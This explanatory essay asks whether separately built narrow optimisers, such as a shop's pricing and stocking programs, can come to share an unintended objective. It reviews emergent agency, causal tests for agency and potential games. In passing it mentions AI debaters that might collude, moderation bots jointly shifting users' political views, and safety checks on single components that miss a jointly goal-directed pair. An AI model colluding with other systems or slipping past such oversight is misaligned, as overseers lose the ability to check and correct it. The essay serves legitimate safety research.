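# Can separately built narrow optimisers come to share one objective without anyone intending it?

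## What the question means and why it is asked

Much software is designed to raise or lower some number. A delivery planner cuts miles, for example, and an advertising system raises clicks. When several such systems from different makers act on the same business or market, their effects combine. Researchers in AI safety have asked whether the combination could amount to one system with its own aim, which no maker chose. They use several terms for this possibility, including emergent agency, collective agency and group agency, and they draw on game theory, biology, economics and machine learning.

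A small grocery shop might use two programs made by different firms. One sets the price of every item each morning, and its maker scores it on gross margin, the gap between what customers pay for the goods and what the goods cost the shop. The other decides how much of each item to order, and it loses points when food spoils or customers find an item sold out. Neither program has any information about the other's score, but each changes the conditions in which the other works. A higher price slows sales, so the stocking program orders less. With little on the shelf, a price cut would bring in few extra sales, so the pricing program raises the price again. After some months the shop may carry a short range of expensive goods that hardly ever spoil. Neither firm asked for this outcome, and whether the two programs can be said to pursue it together depends on what counts as pursuing an objective.

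### The terms

An *optimiser* is a system that searches or learns its way towards high values of some measure. Both programs qualify if they try out options and keep those that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a stricter definition, under which an optimiser must search internally through possible outputs or plans, guided by an explicit representation of its objective. A fixed pricing formula would not meet this definition, however well it raised margins. Nor would a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because a person, the actual optimiser, designed it to. Similarly, the shop's two programs may together drive some quantity up without searching as a pair for ways to do so.

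The *objective* of an optimiser is the measure it acts to increase, whether a designer wrote that measure down or an observer inferred it from behaviour. The written and inferred measures can differ. If the stocking program almost never lets food spoil but often leaves shelves bare, an observer might predict its orders better by assuming it only tries to avoid waste than by relying on its maker's documents.

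*Narrow* describes a program's objective, not its ability. The stocking program could be a large language model that knows chemistry and contract law and still be narrow, because its score depends only on the stockroom. Programs are *separately built* when their makers designed and trained each one without the other. A group acquires an objective *without a designer intending it* when nobody who built, sold or installed the components chose that objective for the group. If the owner had connected the two programs and scored both on the shop's profit, the owner would have chosen their shared objective, and there would be nothing to explain. The case is harder if the owner tries several pairs of programs and renews the contract of whichever pair makes the shop the most money. This is *selection on the whole*, a process that keeps or discards groups by how the group performs. The owner intends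 the profit, but not whatever joint habits the winning pair used to earn it.

### Four meanings of "converging"

In the weakest sense, the two programs converge if they have *shared means*, that is, if both pursue the same intermediate goal. Both would do better with more detailed records of who buys what and when, so if they could make requests, both would have reason to ask for the shop's loyalty-card data. Their final objectives would remain as different as before, and the programs might even compete for what they both use, as they would if the owner could pay for only one data feed.

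In *coordination*, each program adjusts to the other while keeping its own objective. The stocking program learns that prices drop on Fridays and orders more on Thursdays. The pricing program learns when deliveries arrive and times its price cuts to match. Programs can coordinate closely, and hurt customers, without sharing an objective. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a paper about AI agents that organised themselves through a message board, acknowledges that philosophers generally require considerably more than coordination before they call something a group agent.

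A group has an *objective in effect* when one objective predicts what the group does, including how it responds to changes, even if no component has that objective. Suppose an observer proposes that the shop's two programs together maximise takings per metre of shelf. The current shelf arrangement gives this proposal little support, because many other objectives would also fit it. The proposal gains support if, when the landlord removes half the shelving or a wholesaler offers a cheap bulk line, the programs move each time to the arrangement that scores highest on that objective. Without the requirement about changes, the definition would exclude nothing, because anything can be described as an agent that maximises a constant, a measure on which every outcome scores the same. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that such a description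 makes no false predictions but also no useful ones.

They also give a working example from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial, error and reward. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is a small prediction error. Neither one maximises the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does. So a system can have an objective that none of its components has, and in machine learning this is ordinary. But engineers join an actor to a critic for this purpose, so the example doesn't show whether parts built separately would come to work together in a similar way.

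A *merged objective* requires the components themselves to change until they all pursue the same objective. Suppose both firms let their programs keep learning from a satisfaction rating that the owner enters each month, and over a year both programs come to track that rating more closely than the measures they started with. The owner could distinguish this from an objective in effect by moving the stocking program to another shop. If the two programs had only an objective in effect, the stocking program would keep reducing waste and empty shelves there, and the joint result would depend on the program it was now paired with. If their objectives had merged, it would still pursue the common objective in the new shop.

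None of the four is quite what philosophers mean by a group agent. The philosopher Christian List holds that an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) applies this account to collectives. A corporation can plausibly meet that standard. The shop's two programs could together have an objective in effect even if nothing in either program, or between them, represented the shop as a whole. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately set the richer requirements aside and ask only whether treating the group as one agent predicts its behaviour.

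### Degrees of separateness

The two programs in the shop come from different firms, which trained them on different data for different tasks. Many groups of AI systems have more in common than that. Both firms might have adapted the same commercial language model, or one firm might have made both programs. In the most extreme case, the two programs might be running copies of one model that differ only in their instructions.

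Copies of a model make it difficult even to count the agents involved. The legal analysis *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which may cut across the boundaries between instances. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to those bundles, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

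Agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence about whether separately built systems converge. Two copies that favour the same outcome may have acquired that preference in their shared training, in which case they did not converge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of a collective with closely coordinated goals, and such copies can have close goals without any process of convergence. A failure to agree is stronger evidence. If copies of one model fail to settle on a common objective in some setting, systems with less in common probably would too, unless their tasks happen to fit together better.

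Programs adapted from a shared model are only partly separate. If one firm fine-tunes a base model for pricing and another fine-tunes the same model for stocking, the two programs have different objectives but may both keep tendencies from the base model. An observer who saw them grow more alike while working in the same shop would have to work out how much of the similarity came from their interaction and how much was already there when the shop bought them.

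### Where the question arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has claimed that sufficiently capable agents can act as one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, found a similar assumption widespread in informal discussions of AI safety. The assumption is that any system of rational AI agents can, or even must, be modelled as a single agent. He thought the case for it was extraordinarily weak.

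Drexler's alternative was a large and growing collection of AI services. Each would perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, planning a route or developing another service, and together they could cover everything that one general intelligence would cover. He gave several reasons why rational members need not add up to a single rational whole:

- There is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents (the numbers by which each ranks outcomes) into one utility for the group.
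- Agents that each choose well for themselves can end up with an outcome that every one of them ranks below another available outcome.
- Services can compete for the same job or criticise one another's proposals, and their client benefits from the disagreement.
- A person who deals with several systems can choose to consult one or its competitor. A model that treats them as a single entity leaves that choice out.

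He accepted that unification could happen unintentionally. He wrote that some combinations of services could behave like complex agents, since services can in principle perform any task, and that evolution has already produced powerful agents from weaker predecessors. He expected perverse interactions among services to be routine and developers to learn which architectures produce them. He urged researchers to watch for coupled services that develop risky, agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He also noted that there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and said that how to avoid such behaviour needed further study.

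Drexler's reasons seem sufficient to show that a group of services *need not* form one agent. They don't settle whether particular groups *will*, and some of the protections he described don't cover the shop. He held that designers can cleanly avoid adaptive collusion by using fixed functions, which cannot adjust their behaviour to suit another system's purpose, but the shop's programs keep learning after the owner installs them. He also argued that strong optimisation for a bounded task removes any capacity the task does not use, because spare capacity costs money. That argument counts against a merged objective, which each component would have to hold, but much less against an objective in effect, since the two programs could reshape the shop's whole range without either of them modelling the shop. Drexler also relied on diversity, which he considered essential if AI systems are to provide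 independent checks on one another, but this protection weakens as the systems become closer to copies.

By 2025 AI agents had begun to interact in practice, and the possibility that Drexler had left for further study was being listed as a risk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names emergent agency as one of seven factors that can make groups of AI agents dangerous. It defines emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity exhibits but none of its interacting parts exhibits individually, so mere accumulation does not count. Emergent *agency* occurs when a group develops qualitatively new capabilities or goals, even though its components are harmless on their own.

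An emergent capability is different from an emergent goal. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, which is a difference in capability. Ascribing the goal of building a mound also predicts the colony's behaviour very well, but it doesn't help predict a single termite's. Hammond and colleagues ascribe goals only where doing so is predictive, so an emergent goal in their sense is close to an objective in effect. In one of their examples, which concerns capability alone, narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals could together design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. Their hypothetical example of an emergent goal is a set of moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although their makers programmed each bot only to raise engagement or filter out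 unwanted content. It is not obvious that this example passes their own test. Someone would have to show that "shift opinion in this direction" predicts what the bots do better than their separate objectives do, for instance after a change in what users find engaging.

They acknowledge that there was little evidence, and emergent agency is the only topic in their report without a case study. They knew of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central control. But in February 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, and no example of any kind that posed an obvious risk. They also suspected that advanced AI agents might develop group agency more easily than animals, because software can more readily share information, copy itself and update its behaviour.

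*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, made the question more urgent with its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do. The hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills, whereas most safety work assumes it will be a single model that its developer can test before release. In the paper's example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses them, and the first assembles a report that none could have produced alone. Using specialists can also save money, since a cheap one is often good enough. Common communication protocols let agents find and use one another's skills. The change could be gradual,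 or it could come suddenly with a better system for assigning tasks. It could also happen without a central coordinator, in which case people might not recognise it at once.

This hypothesis is about capability and bears only partly on objectives. Tomašev and colleagues describe two forms of patchwork. In one, agents form a group agent, as people do in a company, which may have motivational states distinct from those of its members. In the other, agents trade in a market, each for its own ends, and the market as a whole can do things that no participant can. The market form needs no common objective. They propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by signs such as a network that routinely solves tasks beyond any single member, but these signs would appear in both forms, so a confirmed patchwork AGI could have one objective or thousands.

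### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can prove that, under stated conditions, separate optimisers of a certain kind jointly increase one function. Whether the shop's programs meet those conditions is an empirical question that the proof does not settle. Arguments about goal-directed agents concern what a capable planner would have reason to do. They therefore bear mainly on shared means and deliberate mergers, and apply only to the extent that a system plans. A pricing program that adjusts numbers by trial and error may not plan at all.

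Biological cases in which many living parts act as a single unit can show that such unification is possible. They are weak evidence of how likely the same outcome is in software, which has a different history and much shorter timescales. A simulation can show that a proposed mechanism is enough to produce the effect, given the modeller's assumptions.

Controlled experiments are particularly well suited to finding an objective in effect, because the experimenter can change one thing and watch how the group responds. But the same experimenter usually built the agents and chose their rewards, so it is hard to reproduce a case where nobody intended the shared objective. Comparing models trained by different teams avoids some of this problem, though two models can represent the world in the same way and still have opposed objectives.

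Systems in commercial use are separate and have real stakes, but their records mostly cover outcomes. A year of the shop's receipts would fit two programs that only coordinate about as well as two that in effect share an objective. To tell which pair the shop has, the owner would need to predict how each would respond to some change in the shop's circumstances, before that change happened.

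## How to tell whether a group of optimisers has one objective

The shop owner can always find an objective that explains a year of receipts. For example, an objective could give the two programs one point for every day on which they did exactly what the receipts record, and no points otherwise. The programs would score perfectly, but so would a pair that chose prices and orders at random, if it were scored against its own receipts. An objective that gives the same score whatever the programs do would also fit any receipts. Because of this *triviality problem*, a good fit after the fact is no evidence that a group has an objective. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to work out a reward function from an agent's actions, face the same difficulty because many different functions fit the same actions.

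MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention two ways to exclude objectives tailored to fit the system's behaviour. One is to define objectives without reference to the system's own actions, so that an objective for the shop could refer to weekly takings but not to particular orders. The other is to penalise complicated objectives.

Both rules help, but neither excludes luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock achieves a simple objective, reducing the flow of water, but it would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to change the circumstances and see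 whether the behaviour changes in response.

### Tests for a single agent

Kenton and colleagues used this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A *policy* is a system's rule for turning what it observes into what it does.

In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so the mouse heads right. An experimenter learns little by moving the cheese once after the mouse has formed its habits. But if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is an agent will switch to the left. And if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the side opposite the one it headed for, it should learn to set off away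 from the cheese.

Interventions can also separate final objectives from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it stands, changes to the ice should no longer affect the mouse's policy, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The shop's owner could run a similar test with the loyalty-card data. Both programs might respond to changes in that data, but if they stop responding once the data no longer helps either score, the data was only a shared means.

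Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as the agent, because it adapts to a changed environment and the finished policy generally doesn't.

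Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott and colleagues give a score. They start from a proposed objective. For each level of success that a system could have at it, they construct the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They pick whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than a uniformly random guess. For a single decision with n options, the score is the average of

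log(probability the policy gave to the action taken) − log(1/n).

In a version of the mouse example without ice, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

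The score depends on how hard the objective is to achieve. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and trained a new optimal policy each time. Although every policy was optimal, the score for the reward fell as the goal grew, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system is trying to succeed. Similarly, the fact that the shop is still open is weak evidence that its programs aim to keep it open.

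They also proved that if a system's decisions affect some target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. An observer who relied on the score alone could therefore find that two programs both pursue, say, more customer data, and mistake this shared means for a common objective.

### From one agent to a group

Neither test settles when several agents can count as one. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) considers it a critical gap in AI safety that there is no good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as corporations with their departments and states with their citizens. His working test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour. A corporation often passes this test, but a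 random crowd probably doesn't, because individual behaviour and the physics of crowds predict its movements better.

Kulveit does not think he has a satisfactory answer to what makes a collection of agents into an agent. He wants a theory that represents the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object, and that lets them hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a corporation tries to make its employees more loyal. He leaves developing this theory for later work. He compares the current understanding of the subject to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew parts of what later became one body of mathematics.

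A review posted with Kulveit's essay gives a toy model in which two players can each have an objective while the pair has none. Each player chooses heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. The reviewer ascribes an intention to a choice only if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the *uniquely* best choice. This excludes constant utilities, under which all choices tie. If both players flip, each can have an intention, because each might be playing matching pennies against an opponent whose choice it expects to depend on its own. But no objective for the pair makes two coin flips uniquely best, because some fixed result, such as two heads, would always do at least as well.

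Jørgensen and colleagues supply a general test for groups. It has four steps:

1. Write a causal model of the components. The model states what each component observes and does, how its actions affect the world, and how its policy would change if any other part of the model changed.
2. Write a simpler model in which one agent replaces several components.
3. State how to translate between the two models, both for the values of variables and for interventions. A tax on a thousand people, for example, might become a single change in what their country prefers.
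4. Compare the models. Intervene in the detailed model, let the components settle, and translate the result. Then translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model and let the single agent settle. The results must match for every intervention that the translation covers, and also when nobody intervenes.

If the models match, the remaining question is whether the single agent responds rationally to the proposed objective. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use *best response* as the standard of rationality, meaning that in every situation the agent picks a policy that scores highest on its objective, given everything else. They call an agent *non-trivial* if its policy differs between at least two situations.

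The last condition excludes the rock, but it does not by itself exclude a constant objective for something that moves. When every outcome scores the same, every response is a best response, so a component that changed its behaviour for any reason would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant objective. An observer therefore has to propose an objective that some responses would contradict.

A single-objective model can't predict better than a complete and correct model of the components, but it only has to predict as well to pass the test. Finding one objective for the shop's programs would not show that their separate objectives had disappeared. But observers rarely have a complete model of the components, and without one, a single-objective model could predict better than any other model available.

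### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues suggested that an actor-critic system could be drawn either as two agents or as one. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the one-agent version is valid in a simple case. The actor has two actions. Each action leads to one of two states, and each state brings a reward with some probability. The critic minimises its squared prediction error, so it predicts the true average reward for each action. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction.

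Suppose that action A leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7, and that both otherwise lead to the bad state. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. The critic predicts 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 for A and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66 for B, so the actor picks B. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states and lets the system settle again, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor picks A. A single agent that maximised reward would also pick B before the swap and A after it. The proof covers all values of these probabilities.

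The one-agent model has no part that corresponds to the critic, so it does not cover interventions on the critic. The pair pursues reward only while the critic keeps learning. If the experimenter froze the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing B, and "maximises reward" would predict the wrong action.

The example also shows how inspecting one component at a time can fail. Together, the actor and critic plainly act to reach the better state. But a standard method for reading incentives off single-agent causal diagrams suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state, so a safety team that applied it to each component would clear both.

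The pair pursues reward because engineers arranged it that way: they train the critic on that reward and make the actor follow the critic.

### When the components never respond

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every component's policy stays the same no matter what changes elsewhere. They offer this result as a first example of how to rule out collective agency.

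The proof also assumes that every situation in the simple model corresponds to some intervention an experimenter could make in the detailed one, and that the simple model keeps all the detail in the information on which the group acts. The components follow the same policies in every situation, so under these assumptions the group always responds to the same information in the same way. It therefore never adapts and does not meet the definition.

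The assumption about detail matters because a coarse description can make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, a stocking program might always order ten loaves for an ordinary day and forty for the day before a holiday. If the simple model records only whether the shop will open tomorrow, the program appears to change its policy in a year with more holidays, because its average order is larger.

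This gives some formal support to Drexler's proposal to prevent collusion by using fixed functions. But the protection may fail if people retrain the fixed programs whenever results are poor, because the people and the programs then adapt together.

Agents that run on language models are harder to classify. Such an agent may have fixed weights, so the same text always produces the same distribution of actions. If the analyst's model includes everything the agent reads, the agent's policy never changes, and the proposition seems to apply. But several such agents could still read that conditions had changed and respond together. The proposition excludes a formal kind of adaptation, and a group can adapt a good deal in the ordinary sense without it.

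### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested the method on a larger group by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's welfare is a·q − b·q² − d·Q², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens gain from some pollution at home and lose from pollution everywhere. The interventions lower a, people's taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

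In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only their own choices. The simple model has five players, the countries, whose welfare formulas all have the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in individual preferences into changes in national ones. They then tested the simple model on 500 further interventions, against a baseline prediction that pollution would stay at its original level.

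| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reports worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total welfare | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
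| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The five-player model was certain to do well under VCG. Under that rule a country maximises the sum of its citizens' welfare, and the sum of their welfare formulas has the same form as each one, so the model is exactly right and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median voting result is more informative, because nobody had derived a national objective for that rule, yet treating each country as if it had one still predicted its responses well.

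Under the random dictator, a country's preferences depend on who wins the draw. Even though Jørgensen and colleagues supplied one of the model's parameters directly, it still did worse than the baseline. Part of that failure is probably noise, because a model that doesn't know who won the draw can't predict a particular result closely. The model's poor performance therefore doesn't cleanly distinguish a group that has no objective from one that is hard to predict.

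The simulation shows that a group can have one objective to a greater or lesser degree, and that the rules connecting its members affect the degree. The members' preferences were similar under all three rules, so the results differ largely because of how each rule combined those preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They suggest, but have not run, similar tests on groups of language-model agents, including pairs of AI debaters that are supposed to expose each other's errors but might collude.

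### The test in the shop

Someone has suggested to the owner that the two programs together maximise takings per metre of shelf. A useful test is a change for which this hypothesis and its rivals predict different results. Removing half the shelving may be a poor test, because programs with almost any commercial objective would drop the slowest sellers.

A change in the wholesale price would be a better test. Suppose rice has a fixed amount of shelf space and costs the shop £1 a bag, and that weekly sales are 100 bags minus 20 for every pound on the price. Takings are then highest at £2.50, when the shop sells 50 bags for £125. Gross margin, which the pricing program's maker rewards, is highest at £3, when the shop sells 40 bags and keeps £80 after paying for them. If the wholesaler now charges £2 a bag, the price that maximises margin rises to £3.50, but the price that maximises takings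 stays at £2.50 because takings do not depend on cost. The owner should write down both predictions, raise the cost, and wait for the programs to settle.

If the price stays near £2.50 throughout, the two programs may be pursuing an objective that neither maker specified. If it rises from £3 to £3.50, the takings hypothesis has failed. The owner might then suspect that both programs in effect serve the margin, with the stocking program supporting the other.

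Testing that suspicion requires changing something on the other program's side. The owner could let the fish counter run slightly warm, so that a fifth of the fish spoils, while fish sells well enough to cover the waste. An agent that maximised the shop's margin would keep ordering plenty, but a stocking program that loses points for every spoiled fillet would order less. If orders fall, margin does not predict the pair's behaviour, and the two programs are probably only coordinating.

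The makers must leave their programs alone during the test. If an engineer notices the higher wholesale price and retunes the pricing program, then the engineer has done some of the adapting, as the designers did in the case of the thermostat. Even if the pair responded exactly as one agent would, the owner would not know whether it could have done so without help.

### What the answer depends on

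Whether a group passes can depend on which notion of rationality the analyst assumes. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two agents that have the same objective. In shop terms, suppose the owner scores both programs on profit. A wide range at low prices earns 2, a narrow range at high prices earns 1, and any mixture of the two earns nothing. Once the programs have settled on the narrow range at high prices, neither can gain by changing alone, so both stay there. A single agent in charge of prices and stock would switch to the wide range at low prices, so under best response the two programs do not form one agent.

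The two programs act as a single agent would if each chooses on the assumption that the other will respond in the best way to its choice, because both then pick the wide range. So a merged objective isn't enough to make a group act as one optimiser, and the actor and critic show that it isn't necessary either.

Kenton and colleagues get a different answer for agents with a common objective. They applied their procedure to a game in which a human and a robot share one utility function, and it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error that occurs because the game breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it. For now, someone who used both methods on two programs with the same score might find one agent with this procedure and two with the other.

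The result also depends on which variables a study includes. If it leaves out the thing a system ultimately pursues but includes its immediate causes, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels those causes as the objective. An owner who recorded prices but never margins could conclude that the pricing program pursues high prices for their own sake. Before making any of these choices, an analyst has to choose what kind of system to treat the group as. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a company run entirely by AI systems, which an analyst could treat as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a maximiser of some utility. The same company could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

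Most outsiders cannot run the interventions. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data, and even MacDermott and colleagues' score requires testing other policies in the system's environment. A regulator that has only a pricing program's records cannot run experiments or test policies. Researchers have other measures for groups, such as Riedl's information-theoretic test and the profit-gain index for pricing programs, but a high value doesn't by itself identify an objective.

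The causal test also describes groups whose policies have settled. Learning programs may never settle, because each can keep changing in response to the other, and their policies can cycle. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models do not naturally cover learning, and they leave predicting when a collective agent will form to a future theory.

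## When separate optimisers jointly maximise one function

Two programs that keep adjusting to each other may never settle, but they always do in what game theorists call *potential games*. Each optimiser in a potential game pursues only its own score, yet every improvement it makes also raises a function shared by the whole group. The optimisers need no information about that function, and no designer needs to have written it down. Potential games give the most exact account available of how a group could come to have an objective in effect.

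### Climbing a shared function

A *game*, in this sense, consists of some players, the actions open to each player, and a score for each player at every combination of actions. The players can be people, firms or programs. Monderer and Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. Suppose player i switches from action a to action b while the other players keep their actions, written x. The game is an *exact potential game* if one function φ satisfies

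φ(b, x) − φ(a, x) = uᵢ(b, x) − uᵢ(a, x)

for every player, every switch and every x, where uᵢ is player i's own score. So φ, the *potential*, rises by exactly what the switching player gains. The switch may also raise or lower the other players' scores, but this has no effect on φ.

If the game is finite and players improve one at a time, they must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing alone. Each improvement raises φ, so the group never returns to an earlier combination of choices, and the number of combinations is finite. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) point out in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that the game has the same equilibria as one in which every player's score is φ itself.

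An analyst can test whether an exact potential φ exists without guessing its formula. The test uses two players, each with two actions, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The first player switches actions, then the second does, then the first switches back, then the second does. This returns everyone to their starting actions, so if φ exists, its four changes must sum to zero. Each change in φ equals the gain of the player who moved, so the four gains must also sum to zero. Conversely, if the gains sum to zero around every such four-step cycle, the game has an exact potential.

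Suppose the shop's pricing program can choose a low or a high price, and its stocking program can choose a large or a small stock. Their makers have set these scores:

| Price | Stock | Pricing score | Stocking score | Total | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| High | Large | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| High | Small | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Low | Small | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

From the top row down and back to the top, the pricing program loses 2 by raising the price, the stocking program gains 2 by cutting the stock, the pricing program loses 2 by lowering the price again, and the stocking program gains 2 by restoring the stock. These changes sum to zero, so a potential exists. The last column gives its value, starting from an arbitrary 0 and adding each gain or loss in turn.

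The potential has two equal peaks, one at a low price with a large stock and the other at a high price with a small stock. Neither program can gain by moving away from either peak on its own, but the total score is 9 at the first peak and 7 at the second, so the pair is not maximising the total. If the programs start at a high price with a large stock, they reach the first peak if the pricing program moves first and the second if the stocking program does.

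The guarantee also depends on the programs taking turns. If both respond at the same time to a high price and a large stock, they switch to a low price and a small stock. If they again respond at the same time the next morning, they switch back, and this cycle can continue forever.

Suppose the pricing scores stay the same, but the stocking program's maker changes that program's scores to 2, 3, 1 and 4, in the order of the table. From a low price and a large stock, the stocking program gains 2 by cutting the stock. The pricing program then gains 2 by raising the price, the stocking program gains 2 by enlarging the stock, and the pricing program gains 2 by lowering the price. This returns the pair to its starting point, although each move raised the score of the program that made it. A potential would have to rise at all four moves and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.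 The game therefore has no potential, and the two programs repeat this cycle forever.

### Symmetric interactions

The two sets of scores differ in how each program's choice changes the other's incentives. With the original scores, a low price earns the pricing program 2 points more than a high one when the stock is large and 2 points less when it is small, so the stocking program's choice shifts the pricing program's incentive by 4 points. The pricing program's choice shifts the stocking program's incentive by 4 points in the matching direction, since a large stock earns 2 points more than a small one at a low price and 2 points less at a high price. With the changed scores, this second shift is 4 points in the opposite direction. An exact potential requires the two shifts to be equal in size and direction.

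A similar condition appears in physics. In *Optimal Self-Organization* (1999), Helbing and Vicsek asked why many systems without a central controller seem to optimise something. Their main example is a corridor in which pedestrians walk in both directions. People step aside when they meet someone head-on, and this happens less often once they are among others walking their way, so the crowd sorts itself into lanes. Nobody plans the lanes, but they raise the average speed at which people move in their intended direction.

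In their model, each population a has a local measure of success:

Sₐ = constant + Σ_b Sₐ_b ρ_b

Here ρ_b is the density of population b at that place, and Sₐ_b is the effect of b on a, which is negative if a does better by avoiding b. Individuals drift towards places where their own success is higher. Helbing and Vicsek proved that if the effects are symmetric, so that Sₐ_b = S_bₐ, the total success of all individuals never falls. It rises at twice the rate at which individuals gain from their own movements, because when one person gains by moving away from another, the other gains equally. So in this model, unlike in the shop, the function that the group climbs is proportional to the total.

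If two populations affect each other in exactly opposite ways, so that one gains from being near the other as much as the other loses, the total stays constant however much everyone moves. If the effects are only slightly asymmetric, the total still approximately rises. But when pedestrians walk in four directions, as at a crossing, the model's potential condition fails and no optimal pattern is stable. Circular traffic may form for a while and then break up.

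Even with symmetry, the group may stop at a local maximum below the highest one. Helbing and Vicsek simulated two populations of 200 individuals spread over 40 sites. When individuals attracted one another, they gathered in several clusters too far apart to interact, although their total success would have been higher in a single cluster. Small errors in judging success let the clusters drift and eventually merge, while large errors destroyed the pattern.

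Helbing and Vicsek also argued that symmetry should be common among systems that organise themselves. With two populations whose members do not attract their own kind, a uniform crowd forms a pattern only if S₁₂ × S₂₁ is greater than S₁₁ × S₂₂. If all four strengths are of similar size, the condition fails unless S₁₂ and S₂₁ are nearly equal. The argument depends heavily on that assumption about size. If each population repels its own members with strength −1, patterns still form when one repels the other with strength −5.8 and is repelled with strength −0.2, because the product is 1.16, which is greater than 1. An observed pattern is therefore not good evidence of symmetry unless the observer also knows something about the strengths.

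We have little reason to expect symmetry between the shop's programs, because their makers chose their scores separately. Engineers can create symmetry deliberately, but in doing so they choose what the group will optimise. Helbing and Vicsek proposed creating it in traffic control and computer networks, so that these systems would keep working if a control centre failed.

### How special exact potentials are

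A game with two players and two actions each has a potential exactly when one equality holds, but a larger game must satisfy many more. Candogan and colleagues counted them. If two programs have ten options each, their scores must satisfy 81 independent equalities. With three programs the number is 1,701, though the game has only 3,000 scores. If people choose the scores without regard to these equalities, they will almost certainly break at least one. In the shop, raising a single score by one point is enough to break one.

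A game that breaks the equalities can still come close to having a potential. Candogan and colleagues proved that any finite game splits, in exactly one way, into three parts:

- The *nonstrategic part* contains whatever a player receives regardless of its own action. It has no influence on what the player should do.
- The *potential part* contains the incentives that a single function can explain.
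- The *cyclic part*, which they call harmonic, contains the incentives that send players round in circles. Rock-paper-scissors has only this part.

To split the shop's game, we first average each program's score over its own two options, holding the other program's choice fixed. This average is the nonstrategic part, which we then subtract from the scores. Each pair of numbers below lists the pricing program's value first and the stocking program's second.

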